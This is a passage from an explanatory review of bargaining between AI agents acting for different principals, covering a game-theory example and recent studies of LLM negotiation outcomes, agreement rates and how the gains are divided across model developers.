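Each principal does best with a flexible agent if the other's agent insists, and with an insistent agent if the other's is flexible. If both agents are flexible, principal 1 could get 4 instead of 3 by switching to an insistent agent, and principal 2 could get 2 instead of 1.5, so this is not an equilibrium. The table has two equilibria in which exactly one agent insists, so the principals again face a bargaining problem. In a third equilibrium, each principal deploys an insistent agent with probability 1/3, so with probability 1/9 both agents insist and both principals get nothing.

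Stastny and colleagues call this a trade-off between exploitability and robustness. The trade-off also applies to agents that only lean towards one norm. An agent that draws its favourite welfare function more often gets a better deal from an accommodating partner, but takes longer to agree with one that leans the other way.

### Language models that bargain for different principals

Recent experiments with LLM agents only partly support the 2021 findings. Agents from different developers usually reach an agreement if they can exchange offers, but the division depends on which models are paired.

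The most direct evidence comes from *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), which reports 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over the quantity and price of a supply contract, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. They reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of cases, and the loss from choosing separately came mainly from delay. Agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium, which wasted between 21 and 34 per cent of the best possible joint gain under the experiment's discount factors. However, models were also slow to agree when negotiating with themselves or with others from the same developer, so the delay isn't specific to cross-play.

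Agents can coordinate more easily in this setting than in Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, because an agent that receives an unexpected offer can reply with another, and money allows many compromises between two favourite outcomes. Liang and Xu also gave the agents a common style of instructions, so they didn't test what happens when different developers choose different welfare functions.

Even so, models from different developers divided the joint gain differently. In self-play, buyers got an average of 40 per cent with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models. When the strongest models from different developers were paired, swapping the buyer and seller roles changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. Qwen's strongest model kept only 27 per cent as a seller against other developers' models. Its tendency to favour buyers does not hurt a company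 that runs both sides, but it does hurt a principal that is selling.

Failures are more common when the agents' instructions conflict. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), agents for automated and human-driven vehicles bargained over road space and reached agreement in 750 of 1,080 trials. Pairs in which at least one agent aimed for fairness generally agreed more often than pairs of aggressive agents. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), the agreement rate differed by about 29 percentage points depending on which side was the fair one. Similarly, in the asymmetric Coin Game, a mismatch was disastrous in one direction and almost harmless in the other.

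In *FAIRGAME* (2025), LLM agents played a repeated version of Bach or Stravinsky, and coordination fell sharply when the researchers gave them selfish personalities. Coordination improved gradually over the rounds with every model. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Akata and colleagues improved coordination in the same game by prompting a model to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

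Instructions can also give agents a shared norm. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had Gemini agents bid for shares of a resource. If two agents each bid 0.5, which is the equilibrium, each earns 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they get the same shares and earn 0.9 each. When the prompt explained this advantage and recommended matching low bids and punishing exploitation, the agents approached the best joint outcome. But they all ran on the same model and received the same advice, so the experiment is closer to self-play than to cross-play.

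The Prisoner's Dilemma was one of the easy cases in 2021, when every agent used an algorithm designed to produce cooperation. Language models from different developers have no such common design. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 16 models play each other and themselves in 38 games. Cooperation rates in social dilemmas ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Behaviour varied much less in coordination games, including versions of Bach or Stravinsky. Affonso doesn't report the gap between self-play and cross-play, and the paper gives inconsistent trial counts, with more trials for this part of the study than for the whole dataset.

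The same models also played a game in which each side demands a share of a sum, and both get nothing if the demands total more than 100 per cent. Average demands were between 32 and 51 per cent, so most were compatible. This game is symmetric, and an equal split is an obvious norm. The failures reported in the 2021 study occurred in asymmetric games, which have no such obvious split.

Agents can agree on a deal that is inefficient or unfair. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) measured how close the deals in 160 bargaining tasks came to the Pareto frontier. A Claude model came within a small margin of it in 21.2 per cent of cases and GPT-5.4 in 14.5 per cent. Only about 8 per cent of either model's deals were both near the frontier and fair by the study's standard.

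Some language models may agree so often because they are easy to satisfy. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that LLM agents accepted most offers, while agents that calculated the best response to their beliefs rejected many and bargained harder. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the strongest group never accepted such contracts.

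A stronger model protects its principal from such mistakes, but doesn't always win the larger share. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of the company's employees, and Liang and Xu report that the more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. Liang and Xu found the same pattern among OpenAI's models, but not between models from different developers. The Qwen model was the weakest seller despite being highly capable.

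A principal can also make its agent more stubborn through the prompt. Liang and Xu told each agent how much value it would lose with every round of delay, and these settings accounted for 90 per cent of the explained variation in how the agents divided the gain. A company can understate this loss to its agent, much as principal 1 can deploy an agent that insists on B. The best setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling. Each agent knew the other's stated patience. If principals hide their prompts, an agent can learn about the other's patience only from the offers it receives.
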